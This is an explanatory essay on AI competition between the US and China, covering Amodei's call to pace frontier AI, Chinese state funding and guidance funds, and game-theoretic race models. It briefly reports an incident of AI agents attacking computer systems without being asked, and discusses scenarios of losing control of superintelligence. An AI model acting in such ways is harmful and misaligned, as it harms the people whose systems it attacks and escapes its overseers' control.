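# China's AI programme as a reason for Western coordination on advanced AI

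## What the argument says and what it assumes

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many officials, executives and analysts in democratic countries believe that China's state-backed effort obliges democracies to keep pace with it or stay ahead, and that they can do so only by working together. This belief has shaped subsidies, alliances and limits on chip sales. It has also become a standard reply to people who want governments to restrict AI for safety reasons.

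An exchange in September 2026 provides an example of this reply. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the US company Anthropic, asked developers to slow the improvement of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Much of this needs government support, if only because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without it.

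Leaders in Washington responded quickly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", but added that companies could slow down by themselves if they wished (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). President Donald Trump put the argument as "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

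Johnson rejected more than Amodei had proposed, since Amodei's "pacing" explicitly allows model training to continue. The two men agree about the danger of China moving ahead but disagree about what follows from it. In a passage of his essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei warns of "grave danger", and not only for Americans, if that happens.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

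1. Advanced AI gives decisive military and economic power to whoever leads in it.
2. China's state is pursuing that power.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than a democratic one.
4. No democracy can secure the lead alone.
5. So democracies should coordinate.

This argument is a composite, and few supporters state every step. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, reconstructs a similar case for a single country racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. That case assumes that such AI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Allies play no part in this version. It also rests on national self-interest,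 which the paper distinguishes from the moral claim that the world would be better off if a democracy won. Talk of "the free world" tends to combine the two. The difference matters for a coalition because American self-interest gives Japan or Germany no reason to join unless they expect to share the benefit or accept the moral claim.

The argument depends heavily on what "decisive" means. In the strong sense, it means an advantage large enough for world domination. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises a zero-sum story in which whoever first reaches something resembling AGI wins. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

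*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for the strong sense to hold for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast, because otherwise a rival could build its own system and keep rough parity. The new AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. These conditions are demanding, and they imply the paper's central point, which is that a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would be an equal threat to the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

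In the weak sense, better AI strengthens an economy and an army much as earlier technologies did. According to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in US politics at the end of 2024 was that the US should preserve a general technological advantage over China. They treat this aim as separate from a race to superintelligence. How much a delay matters depends on which sense a speaker has in mind. A few weeks could matter enormously if being one step ahead brings domination, but if the advantage builds up gradually, losing a few months is one disadvantage to weigh against others.

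Even the weak sense needs more steps than its supporters usually supply. Bauschard points out that drones guided by AI still require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, so a better model is not enough to defeat an opponent. He also asks what a country is supposed to lead in. In this debate, a *lead* usually means the number of months Chinese developers take to reach the level US developers have already reached. This is the most useful meaning, but it measures only models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay that accepts the race as a given, divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. It puts America ahead in the first two and predicts that China will do best in applications, such as manufacturing.

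The essay describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which means tolerating models a year or two behind and putting them to work sooner in robots, drones and factories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China can pursue AI energetically without being in a race in the strong sense. An argument is therefore inconsistent if it presents the technology as a route to world domination but describes China's pursuit of it in terms of drones and factories.

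Amodei's essay gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would be worse. Chinese projects would run risks with alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) that American companies are working to prevent, and if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Others stress surveillance and repression. Rendall and colleagues take the fear of AI-enabled totalitarian rule seriously but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. The premise that a Chinese lead would be worse therefore assumes that the alternative is a lead that stays under democratic control, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that much of that control would survive superintelligence.

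The claim that no democracy can manage alone rests mainly on advanced chips, which depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes in passing. "The West" in this debate is therefore a political label for the United States, its European allies and other democracies that work closely with them, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Without those three, the argument for coordination would lose most of its force. Taiwan is the coalition's most valuable and most exposed member, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing disputes its status.

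### Matching, and matching while constraining

Supporters of the argument ask governments for two different things. The first, *matching*, means spending and building enough to keep level with China or ahead of it. A government that wants only to match China funds research and chip factories, helps companies build data centres and, in the Trump administration's version, keeps regulation light.

*Match-and-constrain* adds measures that slow China down. Their chief target is *compute*, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The usual instrument is *export controls*, government rules on which goods firms may sell abroad and to whom. The United States has applied them to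 advanced chips for China since October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American policy combines matching, through programmes such as the CHIPS and Science Act to expand capacity at home, with constraining, through controls to limit what rivals could obtain. Amodei (2025) asked for both in a *Wall Street Journal* article.

Besides chips, access to other developers' models offers a route to the frontier. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, which requires access to the stronger model more than it requires large numbers of the best processors. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Once a company has released such a model, a government cannot use export rules to recall it. A government serious about constraining China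 therefore also has to take a position on who may open an account with an American AI company and what American developers may publish.

The two versions also differ in how much they need allies. Most of the case for coordination comes from the version that aims to constrain China, because an American ban on selling chipmaking tools works badly if Dutch and Japanese firms keep selling theirs. A government that wants only to match China could do much of that alone, since an American subsidy works whatever the Dutch government does.

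Politicians do take one half of the argument without the other. Astral Codex Ten complains that David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. Others make the opposite complaint, that constraining China makes the danger worse. In international relations, a *security dilemma* arises when one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms in turn. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this dilemma. Chip limits seem more open to that charge than subsidies do, since their stated purpose is to slow the other side.

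### Opposite conclusions about safety rules

Every safety measure requires a developer to give up some speed, money or capability, a loss called the *safety tax*. Johnson reasons that American firms bear this tax and Chinese firms do not, so the American lead shrinks. Anyone who believes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster will then find almost any rule too burdensome. Fear of a rival's progress changes how fast and how carefully each side builds, an effect called *race dynamics*. Here, that fear influences legislators as well as engineers.

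Others start from the same premises and argue that part of the lead can be given up for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" parts of it "to get safety right". On this view, a country that is safely ahead can accept rules that would be too risky if it were level with its rival. Bauschard reports that Amodei, in his September essay, argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

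Whether safety rules threaten America's lead over China depends on how large their burden is compared with that lead. An Astral Codex Ten essay estimates the burden of bills that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for the ability to cause mass casualties. It puts the testing at about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a coming model. People at AI companies suggested that staff time and delay would bring the true figure nearer 1%, and the essay allows another 1% for the next round of rules. If America can train a model ten times the size of China's best, a 2% burden reduces that to about 9.8 times. The essay also estimates that selling China advanced chips could cut America's compute advantage to about twofold. These are rough estimates by an author who favours the rules, but they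 would have to be wrong by a very large factor for such laws to decide the contest.

They do not carry over to a slowdown. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, while Anthropic in May 2026 put the American lead at several months at least. If the lead is only several months, the United States could not slow down for that long and stay ahead unless its lead grew or China slowed as well. Johnson's objection is much stronger against a slowdown than against a law on testing and disclosure, and politicians who use "regulation" or "moratorium" for both make it hard to tell which they are rejecting.

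A country that is ahead might not choose to use its lead to improve safety. On 26 September Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He used the size of the lead as a reason to press on. Rendall and colleagues had the same worry about Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that Washington would regard safety as an important goal. Trump's remarks cannot show what another president would do, but they show that a government can believe it is well ahead and still decline to regulate. His administration did not oppose every restriction, however. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity safeguards,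 and had to use export-control law because no AI safety statute existed.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who say that both American camps in the dispute over slowing AI want to contain China and preserve US technological hegemony. State media have an obvious interest in that reading, but it fairly describes one feature of Amodei's proposal, which ties how far democracies may slow down to how far ahead they are.

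### What evidence can settle

Analysts can investigate some of the premises with available evidence. Budgets, procurement records, official plans and the behaviour of Chinese companies can help show what China's state is pursuing. Trade data and smuggling cases can help show whether one democracy could hold the lead without the others. Analysts can also study the weaker claim about power by looking at what AI has done for cyber operations, weapons or growth. The strong claim, that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, is a forecast about a system that does not yet exist, and until it does, evidence can only make the claim more or less plausible.

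The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse mixes fact with value. Researchers can compare how carefully Chinese and American companies test their models, or document how each state uses surveillance, but such findings cannot settle how much danger a society ought to accept to avoid coming second. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind. Two people who agree on every fact about China could still disagree about whether a 10% risk of losing control is worth taking.

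Johnson's refusal also depends on a premise missing from the list, that China would carry on whatever America did. If China slowed too, America would lose little or none of its lead by restricting AI at home. Whether China would carry on is a factual question, but it is hard to settle because Chinese conduct depends partly on American conduct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Johnson himself seemed to leave some room for agreement with China. Reuters reported that on the day he ruled out a moratorium, he said Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another" on AI, though he rejected a transnational agency to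 regulate it.

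## China's 2017 plan, its state funding and the first calls to match it

Most accounts of China's state-backed AI effort begin with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 20 July 2017, and it runs to 2030. American officials have cited it ever since as evidence that Beijing means to take the lead in AI. The plan states that ambition plainly but gives no total budget. Analysts have found its funding much harder to establish than its aims, and some calls to match China's spending have relied on unreliable figures.

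### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council aimed for Chinese AI to match the most advanced countries by 2020, for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It also wanted the core AI industry to grow past 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030. "Related industries", a much looser category, were to pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

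By this measure China is well ahead of schedule. A research institute under the industry ministry estimated the industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030. The estimate calls for some caution because the ministry that promotes the industry also oversees the counting, and sales are a poor guide to who builds the best models. There is no equally simple measure of which country is the primary innovation centre.

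The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and argued that China had to act because the major developed countries were already treating it as a national strategy. It called for civilian and military researchers to share results and for AI to support command and decision-making in the armed forces. It also acknowledged fairly frankly that China was weak in high-end chips and core algorithms and short of top researchers. None of its industry targets concerns superhuman AI, though that doesn't settle whether Beijing aims at superintelligence today.

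The State Council said little about funding. It wanted public funds to guide investment, with the market playing the dominant role. This meant tax breaks for start-ups and smaller firms, better use of existing research programmes, and state money to attract private capital.

### How a national goal becomes local money

Plans of this kind delegate the work to ministries and local governments. The science ministry was to house an office to carry out the plan, and other ministries wrote their own programmes. The industry ministry's action plan for the years to 2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), turned the general goals into guidance for companies, with some measurable targets. Provinces and cities then added their own plans and money.

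Their main instrument is the *government guidance fund*, in effect a state-backed venture capital fund. A city or province puts in money from taxes or land sales and invites others to add more. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, describe the usual structure. A government agency runs the partnership and can veto investments. The outside partners, whom officials call "social capital", are often state-owned companies or state banks. Many funds are required, or at least encouraged, to invest in their home region. Local officials competed to set them up, partly because the rules on fund spending were looser than those on other public spending. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, link the funds' rapid growth since 2014 to a reform of the national Budget Law.

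Individual funds can be quite small. *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026), a round-up of new funds from September 2026, lists a 1 billion yuan fund in the north-eastern city of Shenyang for robots and for AI in the city's factories. A Shenzhen fund for AI, robotics and advanced equipment had a target of 2 billion yuan but started with 600 million. Cities also back companies directly. The AI company 01.AI secured hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

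Local governments also make compute cheaper. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting processors. That November the Financial Times reported that provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting power bills by up to half for centres that used Chinese chips. Research budgets will not include the vouchers, and the electricity discounts may not appear in any AI budget.

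Governments are also large buyers of AI. Beraja and colleagues estimate public purchases at $5.6 billion a year and cite earlier research that found government orders for facial recognition stimulated innovation.

As a result, much of what looks like private finance in China now comes from the state. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). These figures cover the whole market, not only AI. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that about one in three Chinese start-ups took direct state investment between 2019 and 2023, and that state-backed industrial funds now lead even in AI, where funds raised in dollars used to dominate.

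### Why estimates of the spending differ

In July 2018 an American air force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not claim that this was government money or research money, and published no method. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) trace this confusion and try to produce a better estimate.

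They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They started with the finance ministry's report for 2018, which gives totals for basic research, applied research and development but does not mention AI. To estimate the AI share of basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning". For applied work, they read 40 funding calls from a national research programme and counted the sub-projects that involved AI, using both a strict and a generous definition. They then assumed that these shares held for all public research of the same kind. They acknowledged that their military estimate was close to guesswork. For that, they took the science spending the ministry had left unexplained, supposed that some or all of it was for defence, and applied an AI share similar to the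 civilian one.

Acharya and Arnold estimated that China spent a few billion dollars on public AI research in 2018, with a calculated range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They had very low confidence in the end points and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year, because reaching that figure would require far more extreme assumptions. They judged China's spending to be of the same order as what the US government planned for 2020. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese spending has grown rapidly since 2018.

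MIT Technology Review noted that most of China's AI funding seemed to go to civilian research, while most of the planned American budget was for defence. But a later CSET study of more than 18,300 contracts awarded by China's armed forces concluded that China's military might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more, according to the South China Morning Post.

Research budgets leave out the government guidance funds. By the end of 2018 Chinese governments had announced more than a thousand of these funds with targets above $1.7 trillion, but commitments came to only about $584 billion. Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI part from 48 large funds that might plausibly invest in AI, whose targets totalled $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 probably held $209 billion at most. If they invested as fast as the national chip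 fund, which was unusually quick, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Most of them covered many technologies, and on generous assumptions AI businesses would have received between $2 billion and $8 billion of that.

The announced $628 billion therefore amounts to, at best, a little over 1% of that sum in a single year. Part of the drop arises because the announced total covers a fund's whole life, which can be ten years. The larger problem is that two thirds of the money had not arrived. Funds also use their money to buy shares, and the companies selling them may spend little of the proceeds on research. Acharya and Arnold therefore left this money out of their research total and argued that anyone who counts it for China should also count private investment in American AI companies.

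Beraja and colleagues had much better data on the funds and arrived at a far larger figure. They traced shareholdings through four layers of ownership, because some 73% of the money went through intermediate funds before it reached an operating company. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, and 23% of the investment went to AI companies. That is roughly $210 billion, or $21 billion a year.

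However, the category of AI companies is very broad. It includes 1.4 million firms from China's business register. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study, explains that the researchers identified them by searching for AI-related keywords. A firm with such a keyword in its entry may do very little work relevant to frontier AI. The study also describes the $912 billion as money invested in one place and as the funds' total capital in another, and these amounts may differ.

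The study found that government funds were more common than private funds in poorer regions and chose companies that had previously produced less software. Those companies then increased their output faster than privately backed companies, but did not overtake them in total output. When both kinds of investor backed the same firm, the government invested first in 71% of cases. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treat an official's choice as useful information about which firms suit the policy environment. This suggests that state money may matter beyond its size. But the study measured success by the amount of software produced, not its quality, and the Stanford summary leaves open whether the returns justify the investment.

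People can therefore make Chinese state spending look small by citing research budgets, or huge by adding up announced funds. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, complained that nobody could tell how much of the announced money was being spent, who provided it or who received it. Better ownership data has answered part of that for the funds, but the complaint still holds for vouchers, cheap power and military research.

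### The state's commitments by late 2026

The largest single pool of state funding is for chips. China's national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, began its third phase in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), more than either earlier phase had. The fund buys stakes in companies, and in June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

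A deal from October 2026 shows how such investments work. A vehicle of the chip fund's third phase took 15% of a subsidiary of the chipmaker Hua Hong in the city of Wuxi, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). The subsidiary's registered capital rose from less than $7 million to $4.17 billion, so the stake represents about $625 million. A Wuxi investment company took another 20% and a state policy-finance company 14%. The money will pay for a factory using "speciality" processes, which are usually used for products such as power and control chips. The processors that train frontier models are made in a different kind of plant, so counting the whole chip fund as AI spending would overstate the AI part considerably. Other state companies are setting up their own chip funds. China Life, an insurer, planned one of $737 million, according to *Chinese state-owned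 firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026).

The national AI fund, set up in January 2025, is much smaller, at 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). In October 2026 an industry-ministry official said it had invested in a number of high-quality projects. It had disclosed three direct investments by then, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer, and joined a funding round for its competitor Moonshot. It also put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation business, as TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported in September.

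The two known sums make up about 4% of the fund. DeepSeek's round valued the company at 350 billion yuan, so the state's 980 million bought roughly 0.3% of it. DeepSeek could presumably have found that money elsewhere. The holding looks more like official approval than financing, which fits Beraja and colleagues' finding that private investors follow the state.

Beijing has also increasingly emphasised AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative, which aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. At the October 2026 press conference that Caixin covered, the industry ministry said AI use among larger manufacturers was above 30%. Ministries and local governments carry out the initiative through many programmes, so it has no single budget to compare with an American one.

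China's current Five-Year Plan, its fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030. Li (2026), in *China's industrial reboot*, describes an industrial strategy for the period that centres on AI, semiconductors, 6G, robotics and advanced manufacturing. A supporting plan for the electronics industry makes high-bandwidth memory a research priority for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China elevates HBM and HBF in five-year plan, opening a new front* (2026). AI processors need large quantities of this memory, and the 2017 plan had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

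Investment has grown very fast in 2026. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that China's AI sector raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first six months. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) gives a forecast of $139 billion in AI investment for the whole year, about twice the 2025 level, against only $10.7 billion in revenue from models. It also reports a warning in an official Communist Party publication about data centres without enough demand. Such excess capacity would be a familiar result of the system described above, in which many local governments pursue the same national goal at once.

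### Chinese and Western money compared

The table compares these sums with American company spending and the main Western public programmes. It mixes money spent, capital committed and plans announced, so the rows do not add up to national totals.

| Where | What the money is | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Public AI research, rough estimate by Acharya and Arnold | $2.0–8.4 billion | 2018 |
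| China | Government funds' investment in broadly defined AI firms | about $210 billion | Decade to mid-2023 |
| China | Third phase of the chip fund, registered capital | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | From May 2024, over many years |
| China | National AI fund, total size | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | From January 2025, over many years |
| China | AI investment, forecast | $139 billion | 2026 |
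| United States | Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about $400 billion | 2025 |
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act, money for the chip industry | $52.7 billion | From 2022, over five years |
| European Union | AI gigafactories, as first announced | €20 billion ($21 billion) | Announced February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | 2025 spending review, several years |
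| Japan | Public support for chips and AI | 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) | Announced November 2024, to fiscal 2030 |

The figure for American companies comes from the four firms' own accounts and includes spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses. The EU's gigafactories are very large data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. The European Commission has expanded its plans since the first announcement, and it expects private investors to cover much of the cost. Britain's money goes largely to public compute for researchers. Japan's programme supports chip production as well as AI, and the chipmaker Rapidus is one of its main beneficiaries. AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC's $4.9B IPO* (2026) reports that Japan decided to put another $944 million into Rapidus to persuade commercial banks to lend it the rest.

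The two countries differ most in private investment. Private AI investment in the United States is around 23 times that in mainland China, according to an estimate from the research firm BMI in *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026). *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, from the security company Recorded Future, concluded in early 2025 that government-led funding in China probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments, while American private investment was far larger than China's. Both comparisons depend on separating public from private money, and Chen's figures suggest that the two are barely separable in China. The 23 to 1 ratio leaves out much of what Chinese companies receive. But even the forecast of $139 billion for 2026 is about a third of what four American companies spent in 2025.

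For the United States, matching state investment is mostly the wrong goal. Frontier developers need a certain amount of compute, talent and power, and a dollar from Amazon buys as much of these as a dollar from the Treasury. By that standard, America was already far ahead. Converting yuan into dollars understates Chinese spending, because engineers and electricity cost less in China. But imported chips do not cost less there, and the gap is too wide for adjusting for lower prices to close it.

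A Chinese official can also direct money towards national goals, whereas Amazon builds where it expects a profit. This difference may be smaller than it seems, since Beraja and colleagues found that four of the five sectors receiving the most money from government funds were also in the top five for private funds.

The better case for public money is that it can fund things companies will not. An American chip factory that costs more to run than a Taiwanese one may never be built without a subsidy, and few investors will fund research with no product in sight. China's programme matters to that case mainly where it affects those same investments, as its chip fund does. Europe, Britain and Japan have few companies that can spend on the American scale, so their governments have more reason to pay for data centres themselves. But they are trying to catch up with the United States at least as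 much as with China.

If money decided who leads in AI, American companies could stay ahead without help from any ally. The case for coordinating with allies therefore has to rest on the chip supply chain, which the United States cannot quickly reproduce at home, however much it spends.

### The first calls to match

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the first full official case for matching China's programme. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission took seriously China's aim of becoming the world's AI leader within a decade. It asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, and to give the Defense Department at least $8 billion a year for AI research by 2025. It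 also called for public money for chip factories.

The commission wanted to constrain China as well as match it. It proposed a coalition of allies on emerging technology and called for the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in limiting China's access to chipmaking tools. It had therefore proposed both parts of the strategy more than a year before the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022.

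The $32 billion target is nearly four times the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for all Chinese public AI research in 2018, including military research. Chinese spending had no doubt grown by 2021, but the commission was plainly not trying to match a known Chinese budget. One of its concerns was that commercial interests were narrowing the range of American research, which is a reason for public funding whatever China spends. Congress acted on the chip proposals in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but it never came close to the research target, and federal spending on non-defence AI research stayed at a few billion dollars a year.

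In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a more dramatic proposal. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give the AI industry's orders its highest priority rating, which moves them ahead of other customers' orders. The commission did not specify how much funding the program should receive.

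The Manhattan Project is an odd comparison to use in a call for money. It cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion today, and Alphabet alone spent about three times that on capital equipment in 2025. The government gave the atomic bomb project legal authority, secrecy and a single client, which companies cannot supply for themselves. A programme on that model would change who controls frontier AI much more than it would change the amount of funding. The case for such a programme also depends on the strong sense of "decisive", so it is open to the objection that Katzke and Futerman make in *The Manhattan Trap*.

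President Trump took up the comparison a year later for a different purpose. In November 2025 he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs. The order places America in "a race for global technology dominance" and likens the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project. It gives the department a more modest task, which is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories in one platform, train models on the data and use AI agents to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on existing budgets and whatever Congress adds. Its aim is closer to that of the AI+ initiative, which also applies AI across many fields, than to a rush to build AGI.

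### The objection to race talk

Three years before Schmidt's commission reported, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned against describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the harm of an actual race from the harm of talking about one. A race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and it would raise the risk of conflict. Talking about a race can do damage even if nobody is racing yet. It makes people afraid, discourages researchers and governments in rival countries from working together, and leaves less room for slow public discussion of what AI should be for. Worst of all, it can persuade other countries that they must race, and so help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and political leaders to present AI as a shared project with common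 benefits.

Supporters of matching China can reply that Beijing did not need Western speeches to make it compete. The State Council was already writing about "first-mover advantage" in July 2017, before the paper appeared and well before Washington had any programme to match China. On this view, politicians who talk about competition are describing something that already exists. If they kept quiet, China would carry on, and voters would see less reason to pay for research or chip factories.

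The reply is right about the dates, and they show that American rhetoric alone did not start the contest. But the text of the plan also supports the other side. The State Council justified its urgency by citing the plans of "the world's major developed countries", and the US government had published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016. American commissions then cited the Chinese plan to justify American spending. Each government used the other's ambitions as a reason to hurry, which is the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Nobody can measure how much this rhetoric added to the contest, because both countries already had strong economic and military reasons to invest in AI.

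The effect of alarm on the spending figures is easier to trace. Commentators who treated Jamieson's $70 billion as a Chinese research budget reported at least eight times the spending that Acharya and Arnold could find in the accounts.

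## When rivalry makes states and companies cut safety: the models

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that a race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Since 2013, philosophers, economists and political scientists have tried to work out when developers would give in to that temptation, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A claim such as "if we slow down, China wins" rests on several unstated assumptions, and the models help to show which ones matter. They can't be used to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

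### A race that rewards carelessness

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions lower a team's score, which is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

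A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Safety precautions lower a team's score in the race by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when the maximum capability *µ* is large. When *µ* is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

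Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, compared with losing to a rival who is equally careful, is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

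*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity means less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the answer becomes

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

with the same limit of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose otherwise.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader keeps this from being worthwhile by lowering its own safety to

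*s* = Δ/*e*

again up to 1. Two equally capable teams therefore end up taking no precautions at all.

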